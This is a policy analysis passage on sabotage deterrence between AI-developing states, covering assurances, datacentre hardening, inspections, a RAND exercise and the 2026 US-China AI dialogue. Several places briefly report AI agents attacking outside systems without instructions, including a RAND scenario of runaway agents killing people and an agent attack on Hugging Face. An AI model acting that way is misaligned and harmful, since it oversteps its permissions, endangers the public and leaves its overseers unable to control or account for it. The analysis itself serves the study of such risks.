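Now that agents have attacked outside systems without instructions, a state that planned an intrusion could blame a runaway agent more believably than it could have a year earlier. B would therefore do better to judge A by its later conduct, as the Finnish appeals court judged the crew of the Eagle S. A government that quickly stopped the agents, handed over the records and let B's experts question the developers would be hard to mistake for a saboteur. One that gave false information, or let the intrusion continue after B complained, would deserve more suspicion however the intrusion had started.

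### RAND's rogue-agent exercise

Predd and colleagues tested how American officials and analysts might respond to a cyberattack before they knew its source. In this exercise, another of RAND's AGI games, participants played senior members of the National Security Council. A huge cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones and robots against people and disrupted water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

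RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025 with 50 people in all. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former staff, and the rest were analysts. In every run, the players first wanted to know who had done it and whether China was involved.

| Suspected source | What the players favoured |
|---|---|
| **China** | Treating the attack as an act of war, and moving to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
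| **Terrorists** | Building a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| **A rogue AI agent** | Working rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

The players considered these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in containing a runaway AI. A wrong guess in the first week would therefore have punished an innocent state and turned the most useful partner into an enemy.

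When the players could not rule out further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and preventive action. They also asked for a way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on purpose. Predd and colleagues link this request to a need for much faster analysis of AI systems.

The exercise can't show how often a real government would blame the wrong state. It simulated decisions about an extreme scenario, most of the players were analysts rather than officials, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. But the players suspected China early on even without a declared sabotage threat. If China had made such a threat, they would have had more reason to treat the attack as Chinese.

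The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating datacentres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems. B could likewise respond to an unexplained failure by protecting its project without accusing anyone. Under MAIM, though, A might take that protection as a sign that B was preparing to cross the line.

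## Whether assurances, inspections or hardened datacentres change the reading

If B takes A's threat as notice of an attack, A could try to change B's mind by promising to leave B alone if B complies, opening its own datacentres to inspectors, or dropping the threat and protecting itself instead. Advocates of MAIM and their critics both want assurances and better information, but they disagree sharply about protection.

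### The promise inside a threat

The American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" is a deterrent only if it comes with a promise not to shoot someone who stops. Without that promise, the other side gains nothing by stopping.

Scholars long gave much more attention to the threat than to the promise. Kydd and Roseanne McManus combined both in one formal analysis in "Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining" (2017). The promise, or assurance, matters most when the threatening state would be tempted to fight even after getting what it asked for. A would be in this position if B could restart its project at any time and covert sabotage had few drawbacks for A.

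Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argued in "Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances" (2021) that power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe, since a state that can easily punish can also easily make further demands. In their survey experiment, people who read about a hypothetical crisis were less willing to concede when they doubted the promise, independently of any doubts about the threat. Governments may respond differently from members of the public, but the finding would help explain why very powerful states so often fail to coerce weak ones.

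Reid Pauly calls a related problem the "assurance dilemma" in "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't" (2024). The steps a state takes to make its threat believable, such as moving forces into place or giving hawkish officials more authority, can convince the target that it will be punished even if it complies. His main case is the American effort to limit Iran's nuclear programme. If A planted malware in B's datacentres, B would be more likely to believe A's threat but less likely to trust A's promise to hold back if B complied.

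The Cuban missile crisis shows that a promise can work but cover little. In October 1962 President Kennedy publicly offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union did so, and the United States has not invaded. But in June 1963 Kennedy approved a new CIA programme of sabotage inside Cuba. Sabotage is easier to hide and deny than an invasion, so a promise to B would have to cover it explicitly.

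### What A could promise, and how B could check it

| What A could promise | How B could check | What B still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Not to sabotage a project that stays behind the line** | Investigate its own failures | Whether an unexplained failure was an accident |
| **To remove its hackers and malware from B's networks** | Search its systems with a list that A supplies | Whether the list is complete |
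| **Not to move the line** | Compare A's conduct with a published agreement | Whether A's next government will keep to it |
| **Not to race ahead while B waits** | Inspect A's datacentres | Whether A has a secret project elsewhere |

The second promise is probably the most convincing of the four. If A handed over a list of its footholds, it would reveal how its hackers work and lose access that may have taken years to gain. A state planning an attack would lose much more by this than one that wanted only to deter, so the list would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd described. A could still cheat by surrendering its old footholds and keeping its best ones. Giving up footholds would also reduce A's ability to carry out its threat, so advocates of MAIM might not want it to give up many.

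The last promise matters most if B mainly fears falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage threats should be mutual, so that B could disable A's project if A broke its word. B would then not need to trust A, but it would need to see what A was doing.

Kreps and colleagues include Mueller's general advice that promises of this kind work best when the benefits continue for as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side has much to gain by breaking the agreement. A could, for example, supply chips or share research in instalments. A single large reward would be less useful, because B might take it and restart its project, or A might withdraw its protection once B had dismantled something valuable. Gaddafi's overthrow after he gave up his nuclear programme gave other leaders reason to worry about the second risk.

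### Staying exposed, on the model of the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja list measures they think would turn "unstructured preemption" into stable deterrence. States would agree on ladders of escalation, discuss red lines, allow inspections, and avoid hardening their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable system for detecting and stopping violations, or that governments would hurry to build such a system unless the threat of sabotage gave them a strong reason to.

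The precedent for restraint in hardening is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Both countries agreed to stay exposed to retaliation, on the theory that a country with a shield might be tempted to strike first and that its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the shield.

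The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Satellites could check compliance with its most important parts because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build. American intelligence found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. Both sides had also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them, and an AI agreement could borrow that rule for large datacentres.

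But the superpowers limited only the protection of their territory. They went on putting missiles in hardened silos and hiding submarines at sea, because neither wanted its weapons to be easy to destroy. Both sides of the dispute over datacentres can therefore cite a Cold War precedent. Hardening a datacentre is dangerous if the datacentre is like a missile shield, which would let its owner escape retaliation, but sensible if it is more like a submarine, which only ensures that an attacker cannot win by striking first.

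B's datacentre is an industrial site that might become like either a submarine or a shield, and A and B could reasonably disagree about how soon. It is not much like a submarine now, because B has missiles and hackers elsewhere and does not need the datacentre to retaliate. It would be a shield only if it produced an AI that could defeat A's nuclear forces, which Fearon thinks unlikely.

Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable on purpose. Its AI industry is large, spread over many sites and owned by several companies, and he expects a political fight over any attempt to expose it. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to prevent misbehaviour.

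### Staying safe without a threat

Mazarr would replace the sabotage threat with a four-part approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and Washington could make this official doctrine. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt. For the AI industry, that means dispersing and concealing some sites, defending them, and building spare capacity.

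Mazarr admits that the pledges would "hardly sweep away all concerns", because the two countries trust each other too little. He sees them as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them.

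Other parts of the strategy could undermine this reassurance. If the United States wants the fullest possible knowledge of Chinese AI, its agencies will probably break into Chinese laboratories, and Chinese investigators will have trouble telling these intruders from saboteurs. Concealing American sites would also make it harder for China to see that the United States was not racing. Mazarr's pledge not to attack would make the intruders less frightening, but only if China believed it.

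Frelinger and Mueller's proposed strategy, *AGI Rideout*, depends less on promises. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. They say the strategy's priority is to avoid disaster however the race turns out and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, and that it is not meant to win the race or slow it.

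The United States could start hardening its datacentres without China's agreement. Mueller's distinction between protection, threats and reassurance explains why that matters. Threats and rewards depend on what the other side believes about future conduct, while protection can be in place whatever the other side believes. The disadvantages are that a state has to pay most of the cost in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever the state has left unprotected.

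Mueller warns against combining measures that work against each other. A state cannot get the full benefit of both protection and deliberate vulnerability. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. However, many kinds of spare capacity threaten nobody, and most ways of protecting a datacentre add little to a state's power to attack. Mueller recommends these measures, along with better ways of identifying attackers and talks with China about reducing AI risks.

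However, protection does not give B more reason to stop, which is what MAIM's advocates want. In the earlier example, B would stop at the line only if stopping reduced its chance of being attacked by more than 30 percentage points. A believable promise can make that reduction larger, but hardening tends to make it smaller because B becomes safer whether it stops or not. Both resilience strategies would leave B free to begin an intelligence recursion and would rely on everyone being able to survive the results.

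### When hardening calms a rival and when it provokes one

Mazarr expects hardening datacentres to remove the temptation to attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja fear that it will protect a bid for dominance. Whether they are right depends largely on how much harm A expects from B's success.

Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will cross the line. An attack has a 70 per cent chance of working while B's datacentre is exposed, but only a 30 per cent chance once B has buried it. A can attack only once, and attacking means a loss of 8 for A, including the expected retaliation. A can attack now, or wait and attack only if B crosses the line. The table gives A's expected loss from each choice, with invented values for the harm A would suffer if B succeeded.

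| Harm to A if B succeeds | What B does | A's loss if it waits | A's loss if it attacks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | Leaves the datacentre exposed | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| **20** | Starts to bury it | 6 | 9.8 |
| **100** | Leaves the datacentre exposed | 11.4 | 17 |
| **100** | Starts to bury it | 23.4 | 17 |

If the harm is 20, A waits whether or not B moves the datacentre underground. Once it is underground, A would lose more than it gained by attacking, even if B went past the line, so hardening removes the temptation to attack, as Mazarr predicts. If the harm is 100, A would wait if the datacentre stayed exposed, but B's digging gives A a reason to attack before the work is finished, as Hendrycks and Khoja warn.

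The dispute over hardening therefore mostly repeats the dispute over the prize. Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress, and thinks many of superintelligence's advantages would take years to appear because somebody would still have to test the discoveries and manufacture the goods. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a recursion to compress a decade of progress into a year.

The timing of the hardening also matters. If A put the chance that B would go past the line at 10 per cent instead of 30, then even with the harm at 100 A would lose 7.8 by waiting and 11 by attacking, so it would let B dig. B is therefore least likely to provoke an attack if it finishes hardening early, before anyone thinks a recursion is close, or does so after inspections have reassured A. By late 2026 it was becoming too late to harden early, at least for the American companies that say they are moving quickly towards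 automated research.

The type of hardening also matters. Security that keeps out hackers blocks the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder but leaves missiles as an option, so a government determined to stop B might escalate sooner. Spare capacity is less provocative than secrecy because A can see it and can still judge what B is doing.

### What inspectors could check in late 2026

Inspections could lower A's estimate of the chance that B is about to cross the line, and B's estimate of the chance that A will attack anyway. How much they lower either estimate depends on what inspectors can see.

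Large datacentres are fairly easy to find from their construction, cooling equipment and power supply. Counting the chips inside is harder, and inspectors would also want to know if any had been moved. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates where a chip is, partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. This could support an agreement if both sides trusted it. But China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Chinese officials could see a tool that reassures American officials as preparation for sabotage, especially if an American company made it.

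Finding out what the chips are doing is harder still. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training. The developer would give inspectors an account of the whole training run, and they would repeat small parts of the run to check that the results matched the records. This could catch a large secret training run without giving inspectors access to everything. It would require changes to chips or their built-in software, and a way to track who owned them. No two governments are publicly known to have adopted such a system.

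Even this would not tell inspectors whether people were still directing the research, which is what MAIM's red line depends on. They would need to see how instructions, code and decisions moved between staff and AI agents. A developer would have to reveal its most valuable secrets, and it could still keep a person on hand to approve the machine's decisions. A red line set at a certain number of chips would be much easier to check, but it would also restrict a good deal of harmless work and become less useful as training grew cheaper.

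In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose getting around the problem with an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would set standards for making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products or exclude companies that refused. Making AI weapons easier to recognise would weaken one of Jervis's two conditions. The standards would do less about an intelligence recursion, because a company could carry one out in a civilian laboratory on ordinary hardware.

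### India and Pakistan's promise not to attack

India and Pakistan have made the kind of promise Mazarr wants, despite their deep distrust of each other. In the early 1980s, after Israel had bombed Osirak, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its enrichment plant at Kahuta, and India did consider it. President Zia ul-Haq and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi agreed orally in December 1985 that neither country would attack the other's nuclear sites. The two countries went through a serious military crisis before they signed a written agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988. It took effect in January 1991.

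Each country promises not to take, encourage or join any action, direct or indirect, aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. On 1 January each year, the two governments exchange lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude, but there are no inspections.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992. They did so after the Kargil war of 1999, after a ten-month military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they fired missiles at each other's air bases. Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site.

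It is hard to say how much of this is due to the agreement. Both countries have had nuclear weapons for most of the time it has been in force, and radioactive fallout from an attack could have drifted back over the border. The lists may also be incomplete. After the first exchange, each side reportedly thought that the other had left out an enrichment plant. But the agreement survived several crises in which a government could have abandoned it, and it gave each side an easy way to show every January that it still meant to comply.

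India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities had some advantages that would be difficult to copy. Neither country needed inspectors to check whether the other had kept its word, because a bombed reactor is obvious. An agreement about datacentres would have to cover malware, and a country might not be able to tell a breach from a faulty chip. It also helped that neither government gave up anything it was building. Both continued their weapons programmes and tested bombs in May 1998. The agreement is therefore a precedent for a promise not to attack, but it offers little support for the hope that such a promise will persuade a rival to stop its AI project.

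The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange could be worth copying. If A and B promised to spare only each other's declared datacentres, B would have a reason to declare its sites, because the promise wouldn't protect hidden ones. Declaring them would also show A where to attack, but the largest datacentres are already visible from space, so B would be revealing less than Pakistan did.

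### The American and Chinese channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less than this. Their first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people who attended as saying that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

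Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into many kinds of computer system, alarmed the US and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026 and revived their interest in an emergency channel. They announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits after a summit in Washington on 25 September. In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

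The channel is for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. That is the sort of event B could most easily mistake for sabotage. Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

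Bessent gave the most detailed account of American aims in a speech on 10 November. As reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. If they did, each would learn something about what the other's models could do. Inspectors would learn far more, but comparing test methods is a much smaller commitment for either government.

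Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance or which actions count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A covert attack on a datacentre might therefore not count as a major military action.

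In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Mueller advises governments to expect foreigners to believe their actions over their words when the two differ. A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that Washington wanted help with accidents but still meant to hold China back.

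Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were due to lead the next round of the dialogue on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September agreements might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

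Neither government's published description of the dialogue includes a promise not to sabotage the other's AI projects. But the dialogue could give China evidence about American intentions. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory and Washington reported it before the Chinese noticed, the report would be evidence that the break-in wasn't deliberate sabotage, since a saboteur would not want to expose the operation. Washington could do this only if the company knew what its agents were doing, and in July OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out what its agents had done.
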